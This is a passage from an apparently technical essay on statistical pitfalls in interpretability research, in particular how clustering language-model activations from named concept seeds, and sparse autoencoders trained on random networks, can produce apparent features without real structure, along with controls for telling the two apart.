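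Chen and Gao use Hotelling's T², which measures the distance between two centroids relative to the spread within the clusters in each direction. They don't need to estimate the covariance in advance because, if all the points in both clusters have the same true mean, the distribution of T² before clustering does not depend on the covariance. They then condition on the clustering, as in other selective tests. Their test rejected 5.7% of 900 true null hypotheses and, in the setting above, detected 99% of real differences.

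This solution requires the two clusters together to contain at least two more points than there are dimensions, which is 2,306 activations for Gemma 2-2B-it. Ten thousand activations split into three equal clusters would be enough. If they were split into 12 equal clusters, any two would contain only about 1,667, so the researcher would have to reduce the number of dimensions first.

### The gap statistic

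Researchers also use checks that do not test particular pairs of clusters. The gap statistic helps to choose the number of clusters by comparing the data with artificial data that have none. Let W(k) be the total squared distance from the points to their centroids when there are k clusters. This falls as k increases, even on noise, so the fall alone means little. The gap is

Gap(k) = (average of log W(k) over the artificial datasets) − log W(k) for the real data

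The usual rule picks the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1, allowing for simulation error. It can pick k = 1, so unlike k-means, it can indicate that there are no separate clusters.

The answer depends on the artificial data, which usually fill a box evenly. Suppose the real data form one Gaussian cloud in a plane that lies almost along a diagonal line. Cutting the cloud in half reduces W by 64%. If the sides of the box are parallel to the coordinate axes, the artificial data fill a square, and the best cut reduces W by only 37.5%. The gap therefore rises by 0.54 from one cluster to two, and the rule wrongly picks more than one cluster.

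If the box instead follows the principal axes of the data, it is also almost a line, so cutting it in half reduces W by 75%. The gap then falls by 0.37, and the rule correctly gives one cluster. The coordinates of activations are correlated, so the choice of box matters for them too.

The gap statistic uses distances, so its result is less likely to be distorted by centroids that match their seeds but explain almost none of the variance. Even when the gap statistic gives the correct number of clusters, it doesn't show that any of them represents anger.

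### Cluster stability

Another common check is to repeat the clustering on new samples, random subsets or different starting points and measure how often the same points end up together. Clusters can pass this check even when they don't match real groups. K-means looks for the division with the smallest total squared distance, and if one division is better than all others for the distribution as a whole, large samples will lead to nearly the same division each time.

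Clusters can be extremely stable even when the data form a single group. Given one Gaussian cloud with variance 25 along one axis and 1 along the other, k-means cuts it in half across the long axis, through the densest part of the data, from almost any pair of starting centers. By a rough calculation, boundaries fitted to two separate samples of 10,000 points would divide more than 99% of points the same way.

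Real clusters can also be unstable. If the data contain three equally distant groups of the same size and the researcher asks for two clusters, k-means has to merge two of the groups, and which two it merges may change from sample to sample.

Fixed seeds can make clusters stable across samples even when no division of the data is better than the others. On noise with equal variance in every direction, random starting points lead to different divisions, but the same anger and fear seeds give nearly the same two clusters in every large sample.

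## How interpretability studies cluster activations

Few published studies cluster activations from named seeds such as "anger" and "fear". Most take their starting centres from the data and name the clusters afterwards, or skip clustering and average the activations of texts that already have labels. Neither practice can reproduce a researcher's seed, because neither groups activations by their similarity to a vector chosen to represent a concept. The risk arises when a researcher assigns activations to the nearest named vector and then averages each group. A limited search found one published method similar to this, and no study that had tested such a procedure on noise.

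### Clusters named after they form

Some methods cluster activations without starting centres. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) merges similar activations from BERT, an early language model, into larger and larger groups, which people then label by hand. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) also clusters first, then uses an alignment function to match the clusters to human-defined concepts.

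Other methods take their starting centres from the activations. Shafran and colleagues describe the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as mixtures of up to 32,000 Gaussian clouds, each with its own ten directions of variation. They get the starting centres by running k-means on 4 million activations, then fit the clouds to 100 million. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) train a codebook (a fixed-size list of vectors) and assign each encoded activation to the nearest entry. The first entry starts at the point farthest from the mean, and each later one at the point farthest from those already chosen. After training, they average the activations assigned to each entry. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) compares random codebooks with ones that start from k-means centroids.

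These methods would also find clusters in noise, but they can't return a seed for anger unless someone supplied one. The choice of starting centres still affects the result. Shafran and colleagues trained the same mixture from three kinds of starting centres until the fit stopped improving, which took between 26,000 and 39,000 steps. The final centres were 72 units apart on average when they started from random vectors, 108 from k-means and 144 from randomly chosen activations, so training on real activations had not erased the differences between the starts. The comparison measures only the distances between centres, not their directions, but it suggests that named seeds could also survive long training.

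*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses a procedure much closer to one pass from fixed seeds, except that the seeds are real activations. The algorithm processes activations one at a time. Each joins the region of the nearest existing seed if it is within a set distance of that seed, and otherwise becomes the seed of a new region. The seeds never move, but the algorithm also records the mean of each region's members. Rumbelow built regions from Gemma-2-2B activations in five different orders and paired up similar regions between runs. Rumbelow also gave each region a reliability score, which favours regions with many members that point in similar directions. The average cosine between paired region means was 0.80 to 0.83 for the highest-scoring fifth of regions and 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth. Even the highest-scoring regions therefore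 depended somewhat on which activations came first.

### How names can mislead

A researcher choosing among thousands of clusters can find one that fits almost any name by chance. Rumbelow tested the regions on 500 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in text, and for each concept picked the region that best separated 72 texts with the concept from 72 without it. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores of all 5,796 regions were independent noise, the best region would still reach about 0.68 on those 144 texts.

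That luck would not carry over to new texts. Rumbelow scored each chosen region on 72 other texts, and the average score was 0.937, close to the 0.946 for a difference of means computed from the labelled texts. The regions therefore detect the concepts they were matched with. This doesn't show that each region is a separate cluster, because a well-placed piece of a continuous cloud of activations could detect a concept just as well.

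Reading a few examples from a cluster is a weaker check. Recursive k-means on activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, forms 64 clusters and then repeatedly splits each one in two until there are 2,048. K-means can split any set of points in two, so the number of levels is not evidence of structure. A judge model could tell 20 snippets from one cluster apart from 20 snippets from different clusters about 97% of the time. For features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, the rate was 79%.

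This comparison favours the clusters because, with 64 clusters, the 20 snippets for each were the closest to its centre out of roughly 161,000 candidates, whereas those for each SAE feature came from only about 39. Similarity among the snippets closest to a cluster's centre is weak evidence that the other 99.9% of its members are similar.

Shafran and colleagues had a language model label each cloud from 25 texts that fitted it well. The instructions allowed the answer "no pattern", but neither the model nor the human annotators chose it often, and the paper leaves that answer out of its results. This could mean that nearly every cloud has a theme, or that people and language models find a theme in almost any set of texts. Mixing in random sets of texts would show whether they do.

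Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, refer to their clusters by number instead of naming them, because the clusters matched only weakly with labels for what each sentence was doing. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, navigate small text mazes, and averaged its activations over each sentence of its reasoning. They then used k-means to group 25,000 sentences into 12 clusters. Separately, the same model had labelled sentences by function, such as reading the maze or working out a move. The normalised mutual information between the clusters and these labels was only 0.131. A perfect score of 1 isn't possible when the numbers of groups differ, but 12 equal clusters nested inside four equal categories would still score about 0.72.

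One result from the study shows how a cluster could have been misnamed. Cluster 6 was 2.07 times as common as expected when the model's preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one. A researcher who looked only at those moments might have called it the "mistake" cluster. But it was also 1.77 times as common as expected when the preference changed from a bad move to a good one, so it seems to accompany changes in preference in general.

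Okcu and colleagues also checked whether the clusters merely reflected how far the reasoning had progressed. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model settled on its final choice, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same reasoning. So the cluster is related to where the model settles on its choice, which they measured independently, but the cluster's meaning remains unclear.

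Yu and colleagues test their clusters without relying on the clusters' names. They remove the part of an activation that lies along its cluster's average and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. For news classification, the change was 0.73 in RoBERTa, a model trained for that task, but only 0.03 in Llama-2-7B. With ordinary k-means, the changes were 0.72 and 0.01. The effect in this test therefore depended far more on the model than on the clustering method.

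### Averages over labelled texts

The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues are averages over stories written to express each emotion. The stories determine which activations go into which average, and the activations themselves play no part. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) similarly averages the activations of examples that show a behaviour, such as a particular step in reasoning, and subtracts the average over all examples. If a fraction f of the examples show the behaviour, this gives

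mean with the behaviour − overall mean = (1 − f) × (mean with it − mean without it)

The result has the same direction as an ordinary difference of means and is only shorter.

If the activations are noise and the labels are independent of them, the average activation for each label tends to zero. In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, one k-means pass over 10,000 noise vectors gave centroids with a seed alignment of 0.58. An average of 833 labelled noise vectors, the size of one of those clusters, would typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 with any direction chosen in advance. With more data, the length of this average would shrink from about 2.2 towards zero, whereas the length of the k-means centroid would approach 1.70.

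With a small sample, a direction can still appear to separate two concepts when the data are only noise. Suppose a researcher randomly labels 200 noise vectors in 2,304 dimensions, half "anger" and half "fear", and takes the difference of the two means. By a rough calculation, this direction would sort the same 200 vectors correctly more than 99.9% of the time, because each vector helped determine the mean of its own group. It would sort new noise vectors correctly half the time. Galeone and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their directions on held-out questions.

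The labels may also correlate with something other than the concept, such as dialogue in angry texts. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) lists other problems from earlier research: concept vectors often respond to unintended meanings, overlap when concepts tend to occur together, and give unstable results across layers. In one of the paper's example images, the vector for "person" responded to a dog reflected in a car mirror.

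Averaging over a whole text can also hide a concept that only a few tokens express. In a collection of texts annotated for emotions, Goldberg and colleagues detected emotions with an F1 score of 0.28 when they used each text's average activation, and 0.45 when they used its highest-scoring tokens. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

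Labels can help detect when clustering has only returned the concept directions it started from, but only if the labels don't depend on the activations. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that weights each activation by the model's own output, for example by how much more probability the model gives to a female term than to a male one. The model computes those probabilities from its activations, so the weights depend on the activations too.

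Suppose noise replaced the activations at one layer and the rest of the model ran as usual. By Stein's lemma, the weighted average would be proportional to the average gradient of the weight, so it would point towards activations that make the model favour the female term. This direction would reflect a property of the later layers rather than a vector the researcher supplied, but it would appear even if the activations contained no gender clusters.

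### Clusters within labelled groups

Some studies sort activations by label and then cluster within each group. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) do this with an image classifier in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, running k-means separately on the images of each class and using the centroids as prototypes (typical examples). They warn that prototypes chosen in advance may introduce bias and miss some of the variety in the data.

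They also tried using the classifier's weight vectors as prototypes. The classifier has one weight vector for each class and scores that class by taking its dot product with an image's activation. The average cosine between these vectors and the activations of their own class was about 0.5 on all three datasets, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 when they used one k-means centroid per class, which is the class average.

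A direction that recognises a class well can therefore poorly indicate where the class lies. For example, the centre of a real anger cluster could differ considerably from a seed direction that detects anger accurately, so low alignment with the seed does not rule out a real cluster.

*IDEEA* (2026) uses clusters within labelled groups to steer language models. It runs k-means separately on activations with and without a concept, forms the same number of clusters in each set, and pairs each cluster with one from the other set. The difference between each pair's centroids gives a steering direction, and the method chooses a direction to suit each input.

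The labels guard against a false difference between the overall means of the two sets, but not between the clusters within them. If both sets were pure noise, the difference between their overall means would shrink to zero as the data grew, while the differences between paired centroids generally would not. With two equal clusters in each set, every centroid would lie about 0.80 standard deviations from zero. A researcher could mistake the differences between paired centroids for several ways in which the model represents the concept. Improved steering on new inputs would be better evidence for that interpretation than the existence of these directions.

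### Assigning activations to named prototypes

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match to seeded clustering, a method that aims to detect false answers with very few labels. They start with 32 labelled question-and-answer pairs for one dataset and 64 for each of three others, and fit two prototypes, "truthful" and "hallucinated". For each unlabelled answer, they take the last token's activation in the final layer, scale it to length one, and use the EM formula from the first section to calculate the probability that it belongs to each prototype. They then adjust the assignments so that the share of truthful answers matches the share among the labelled examples. The 128 most confidently assigned answers join the labelled set, and training repeats on the larger set until it converges. Each update keeps part of the old prototype,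 so the starting prototypes lose influence more slowly than in k-means.

On pure noise, the two-seed result would apply, so the answers assigned to the two prototypes would have averages that differ along the line between the prototypes, whatever the prototypes were named. Keeping only the most confident assignments would strengthen this effect, as selecting patches with a template does in microscopy. High confidence means only that an answer fits one prototype much better than the other.

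Unlike simple seeded clustering, the method also learns a vector that it adds to the activations at an earlier layer, to make true and false answers easier to separate. Park and colleagues tested the prototypes with and without this vector in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the AUROC on held-out questions as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

| Activations | Data used | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
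|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Labelled only | 52.2 | 50.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 |
| Unchanged | Labelled and assigned | 52.0 | 50.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| With learned vector | Labelled only | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
| With learned vector | Labelled and assigned | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |

Without the learned vector, the procedure still produced a "truthful" and a "hallucinated" prototype, but classifying answers with them was barely better than guessing. Assigning more answers to the prototypes improved results on two datasets and slightly worsened them on the other two. A classifier trained on the model's unchanged activations from a fully labelled dataset scored 78.2 on TruthfulQA, so the activations did contain information about truth that the prototypes did not capture, even after repeated assignment.

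With the learned vector, the assigned answers improved the score by 3.2 to 4.9 points. Park and colleagues also compared the assigned labels with the true ones. When they added 128 answers, 95.3% of the labels were correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell to 81.8% with the largest number of answers they tried.

These tests compare results with independently judged answers, and they support the method far better than a high cosine similarity between the first and last prototypes would.

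We found no study that initializes k-means or an SAE's dictionary with several named concept vectors, so it remains an open question how closely the clusters or features learned from real activations would resemble those vectors.

### Do activations form clusters?

A researcher's choice of seeds matters less when activations form tight, well-separated clusters, because most reasonable starting points lead to the same groups. If the activations form a continuous cloud, the seeds largely determine the boundaries between groups. Published results suggest that which of these structures appears depends on the model and the concept.

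Some concepts appear to be very well separated. Rumbelow built regions from 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts without using the labels. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, 2% to 23% of harmful prompts in Gemma-2-2B fell in regions that contained only harmful prompts, depending on the layer. After instruction tuning, 99% did at the best layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B the figure reached 100%. Shuffling the labels in the untuned models reduced their figures to almost nothing, so small regions alone don't explain the purity. Pure regions still don't prove that a gap separates harmful from harmless prompts, because small regions on either side of a boundary through a single cloud would also be pure.

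In Gemma-2-2B-it, the number of regions ranged from 226 to 18,674 depending on the maximum distance Rumbelow set for an activation to join an existing region, so it is not a count of natural clusters either.

Other results look more like a continuous cloud. Okcu and colleagues tried HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense areas separated by sparser ones and leaves out the remaining points. It left out 77.1% of the reasoning sentences. This wasn't visible with k-means, which assigns every sentence to a cluster. The result doesn't prove that those sentences have no clusters, because density is hard to estimate in many dimensions.

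Shafran and colleagues found that neighbouring clouds often share a theme. Of the 670 clouds they examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. A concept such as emotion may therefore span many adjoining clouds. In Gemma-2-2B the clouds mostly gathered around particular words, while in Llama-3.1-8B more of them covered broad topics. Clustering from an "anger" seed in Gemma could therefore find a real cluster that has more to do with the word "angry" than with the emotion.

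K-means with roughly 4,000 to 16,000 clusters also accounted for 72% to 87% of the variance in activations from Pythia-70M, a small model with 512-dimensional activations. Simple SAEs achieved similar figures, and better ones exceeded 90%. The activations are therefore not pure noise, for which 16,000 clusters could account for less than 4% of the variance in 512 dimensions, given unlimited data. But these figures don't necessarily show that the activations are strongly clustered.

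But a single stretched cloud could produce the same result. Suppose 90% of a Gaussian cloud's variance lies equally along five directions. Dividing each direction into seven well-chosen intervals gives 16,807 cells, and the cell averages would account for about 86% of the total variance. So we can't tell from the share of variance whether there are gaps between clusters.

Goldberg and colleagues measured separation along concept vectors more directly, by comparing the scores of tokens that belonged to a concept with those of tokens that did not in a dataset of annotated images. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens with the concept scored above the 98th percentile of those without it. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, their means would be about 1.8 standard deviations apart. Two such groups of equal size form separate peaks only when their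 means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, and the gap must be larger when one group is much smaller, as tokens that express a given concept usually are.

Assigning pure noise to the best of 12 perpendicular seeds moves each cluster's centroid by 1.63 standard deviations along its seed. That is close to the shift of a concept that really moves activations by about 1.8, so a researcher couldn't easily tell from the centroid's position how much of the shift came from the concept and how much from the assignment. The comparison is rough, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. For concepts as distinct as harmful requests in an instruction-tuned model, the seeds probably matter much less.

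The scores that Goldberg and colleagues measured do not follow bell curves exactly. Among tokens that contain a concept, a small share score far higher than the rest and are much easier to distinguish from tokens that lack it. A researcher could get clearer groups by clustering only the highest-scoring tokens, but this would introduce the same selection bias as picking particles with a template.

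## Experiments with random networks and random features

The experiments closest to a noise test for seeded clustering apply other interpretability methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a method finds a "feature" in such a network, that feature must come from the input text, the architecture or the method itself. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and simple classifiers both find plausible features in these networks. But the networks still process text, so their activations have structure that pure noise lacks. Also, none of the experiments starts from named seeds.

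### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE reconstructed each activation from 32 of its learned directions, or latents.

They compared each trained model with three random versions of it. The first was the model before training. For the second, they redrew every weight from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, replacing a token's embedding with a new Gaussian vector every time the token occurred.

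To score a latent, a language model (Llama-3.1-70B) read passages that activated it and wrote a description. The same model then saw passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score is AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. For 100 latents from each SAE, the scores for trained and random models were similar, while the control's scores were near chance.

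Heap and colleagues plot these results without listing averages, but they print the scores of two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer of the largest model. The table gives the averages of these scores for the trained model and for the same model before training.

| Layers | Model | Description score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | Trained | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 12 | Before training | 0.81 | 0.08 |
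| 16 to 28 | Trained | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 16 to 28 | Before training | 0.87 | 0.09 |

Each row covers only eight latents, so small differences mean little. Over all 16 latents, the averages are 0.85 for the trained model and 0.84 for the untrained one. The four control latents from layers 0 and 4 scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones, and often far better than those of the control. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the two models tested.

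The description score is not very sensitive to the quality of an SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four latents active at a time reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard one, but its descriptions scored about the same. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the description is right. One latent from a random network scored 0.946 with the description "Polite expressions of gratitude", but all five of its printed examples contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir".

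### Measures that separate trained from random

The last column of the table does distinguish the two models. Token entropy measures how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If a fraction pᵢ of the total activation falls on token i, the entropy is

−(the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ over all tokens)

up to a scaling factor. It is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token. In trained models, the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. One latent in a late layer of a random network responded only to "vegetables", which is easy to describe and gave a score of 0.960.

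The control's latents responded to an incoherent mixture of tokens and had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. The trained models, by contrast, had some latents with both high entropy and a high description score. One such latent, in layer 16, responded to numbers in addresses and had an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.957. In the random models, descriptions generally became less accurate as entropy rose.

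In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features, and others that responded to arbitrary-looking subsets of contexts such as computer code. They could not make much sense of the latter, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

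Defenders of SAEs cited this result when the Pythia experiments appeared. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant blamed the evaluation method and offered to bet that features from random networks would look much worse on inspection. Another argued that the scores are similar because single-token features are the easiest to describe. The entropy results support this explanation. It is also compatible with Heap and colleagues' conclusion that SAEs may well capture more from trained models but that average description scores don't show it.

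### Why random networks have readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses, both involving superposition, in which a vector is a sum of a few active features from a set that has more features than the vector has dimensions.

Their first hypothesis is that text is already in superposition when it enters the network, and random layers preserve this. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

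Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The feature strengths z stay the same and only the directions change, so an SAE can look for the same features in the output as in the input. Random matrices also preserve angles fairly well. By a rough calculation, two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 will usually have a cosine between 0.47 and 0.53 after multiplication by a random 2,304 × 2,304 matrix.

The second hypothesis is that random networks strengthen this structure or even create it. Heap and colleagues generated 256-dimensional vectors from 512 features, with about five active at a time. For comparison, they generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed much less total activation to reconstruct the feature-based vectors than the noise. Most of that difference disappeared after both datasets passed through a small random network, which suggests that the network made even Gaussian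 noise look sparse. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. The experiments make both hypotheses plausible, but they don't establish which matters more in a full language model.

### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. An SAE's encoder vectors determine which latents respond to an activation, and its decoder vectors are the directions it adds together to reconstruct that activation. They tried three baselines:

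- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, while the decoder and the thresholds for responding train normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table gives results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. In the probing test, a classifier uses the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as a profession or a sentiment. Random guessing would score 0.5. The editing test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact without affecting others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

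| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also tested how well a language model could use a description of a latent to predict which texts would activate it. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

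The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. It quotes the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did that well on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

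Some of the tests also have little power to detect a difference. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the benchmark suite that supplies the probing test and found that two of its metrics should not be used at their standard settings and that the others are noisy and poor at telling SAEs apart.

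The baselines are only partly random. If a decoder vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value, it also has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, whose direction the SAE can learn. The vector could therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature of the model, whereas a random vector would typically have 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which reduces the perpendicular part to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The other two baselines each train half of the SAE. All three use activations from a trained model, in which even a random direction can carry information about a concept.

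An experiment on artificial data avoids these complications because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all from among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data fairly well without finding most of the directions that produced it.

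They also observed how far decoder vectors move in ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder vectors had barely moved from their random starting values. After 10% of the steps, many still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting values. An SAE that started from vectors for "anger" and "fear" might therefore fit the data well and return vectors close to those whether or not the model used them.

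*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* supports the same conclusion. It compares the decoder vectors of SAEs trained from different random initializations. When compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between these vectors was within 1.5% of that expected between random dictionaries. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that training has replaced the starting directions with features of the model.

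### A random BERT and film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some where the signal appeared to predict emotional content.

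The paper reproduces this with BERT after randomising all its weights. It averages the activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and finds the main directions of variation at each layer. Several of these directions correlate with whether the review is positive or negative, at the usual 5% threshold. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. A simple classifier trained on the activations also does better than guessing, but for a different reason. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence is roughly a scrambled record of its words, and a classifier can learn to tell "awful" from "wonderful" in it.

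An appendix therefore compares the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher runs the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The appendix applies this test to three kinds of information that classifiers can read from activations.

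For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing on 1,000 sentences, with large effects, but no layer could be distinguished from the random networks. Overfitting may have hidden a real difference, because each classifier had 768 inputs and only 900 training sentences. BERT's advantage over the random networks tended to grow in the later layers.

For parts of speech, the effects shrank substantially, and only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the tokens themselves.

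The third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but this standard deviation measures the spread among random networks, so even a modest improvement can be many standard deviations.

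### The argument about multiple explanations

Comparing results with those from random networks removes only some false findings, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The deeper problem is that incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. The six points around a circle are a simple example, because the left-right and upper-lower clusterings have the same total squared distance.

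The paper gives the example of a network in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Switching off only A or only B leaves the output unchanged. One researcher could conclude that the network works through A and another that it works through B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right, because both are equally simple. Setting A and B separately to chosen values would show that both can control the output.

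The paper answers five alternative views. Some researchers think better methods will solve the problem, but the paper notes that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies that aren't labelled as such. Others believe a network implements one true algorithm, but they still need evidence that singles it out. A third view appeals to simplicity, which can narrow the choice but not settle it, as the example shows. A fourth treats explanations as descriptive statistics, which suits claims about what activations look like but not what a component does. The last judges explanations by their usefulness. The paper largely agrees, but adds that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty.

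It exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. A researcher can therefore use seeded clustering to look for an anger feature, as long as she doesn't treat the resulting centroid as confirmation that the feature exists.

### From random networks to seeded clusters

The studies of random networks show that a method can produce plausible features without any learned computation. They are weaker evidence about whether seeded clustering creates features that are not there, because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose a researcher computed an anger direction in a random network from angry and calm stories. The direction would reflect the different words in the two sets, and clustering from it might find a real group of activations for tokens such as "angry". The centroid would then resemble its seed partly because that group exists, even though the network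 had learned nothing about anger.

Heap and colleagues' control is closer to structureless data because its inputs contain no information about which word is which, but it isn't pure noise because the vectors pass through trained layers. Its latents had description scores near chance, whereas one k-means pass over pure noise can give a high seed alignment. The results differ because a description has to predict which tokens activate a latent, and noise is unrelated to the text, while seed alignment only compares two vectors that both depend on the seed. A description test on new text could therefore detect a centroid that came from noise, but might not detect one that merely reflects particular words.

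Seeded clustering would produce centroids that resemble their seeds even on a random network, because after one k-means pass from seeds of equal length, each centroid matches its own seed better than any other seed, whatever the data. Trained and random networks could differ in how strongly the centroids align with their seeds, but no published study appears to have measured that difference.

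## Controls that separate a real cluster from a returned seed

The researcher with anger, fear and joy seeds can test her centroids by comparing them with what the same procedure returns on data without clusters, or from seeds that don't represent any concept. Splitting her activations in half and checking whether the two anger centroids agree is not enough if both halves start from the same seeds, because the centroids can then agree very well even on noise.

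### Cross-validation from shared seeds

Take the earlier example of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions with 12 perpendicular seeds. The part of each centroid that comes from the seeds has a squared length of 2.895 and is identical in both halves. Only the leftover noise differs. With M points in all, the expected cosine between matching centroids from the two halves is about

2.895 / (2.895 + 4,096 × 12 / (M/2))

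This is 0.23 for 10,000 points, 0.75 for 100,000 and 0.97 for a million, so a larger replication only looks more convincing.

Shared seeds can also produce agreement on a wrong division of real clusters. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg, 2009) studies two Gaussian clusters on a line with unlimited data, where k-means starts with two centres near one cluster and one near the other. If the clusters are 14.5 standard deviations apart and the smaller one holds a fifth of the points, each centre stays in the cluster where it started. So if a researcher's anger and irritation seeds both lie in one real cluster, k-means would split that cluster in two, and would do so the same way in each half of her data.

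Starting the halves from different seeds removes this cause of agreement. The halves can still agree without real clusters when the activations vary much more in some directions than in others, because repeated passes then lead most seeds to the same split of a single cloud.

Squared error on held-out data is no better as a check. Fu and Perry (2017) explain in *Estimating the number of clusters using cross-validation* that it keeps falling as the number of clusters rises. For a single bell curve with variance 1, the best two centres leave a mean squared error of 0.36, the best three 0.19 and the best four 0.12, on new data as well as old. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the 12 centroids have a lower squared error on new noise than a single centre does if they are computed from more than about 17,000 points.

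### Surrogate data

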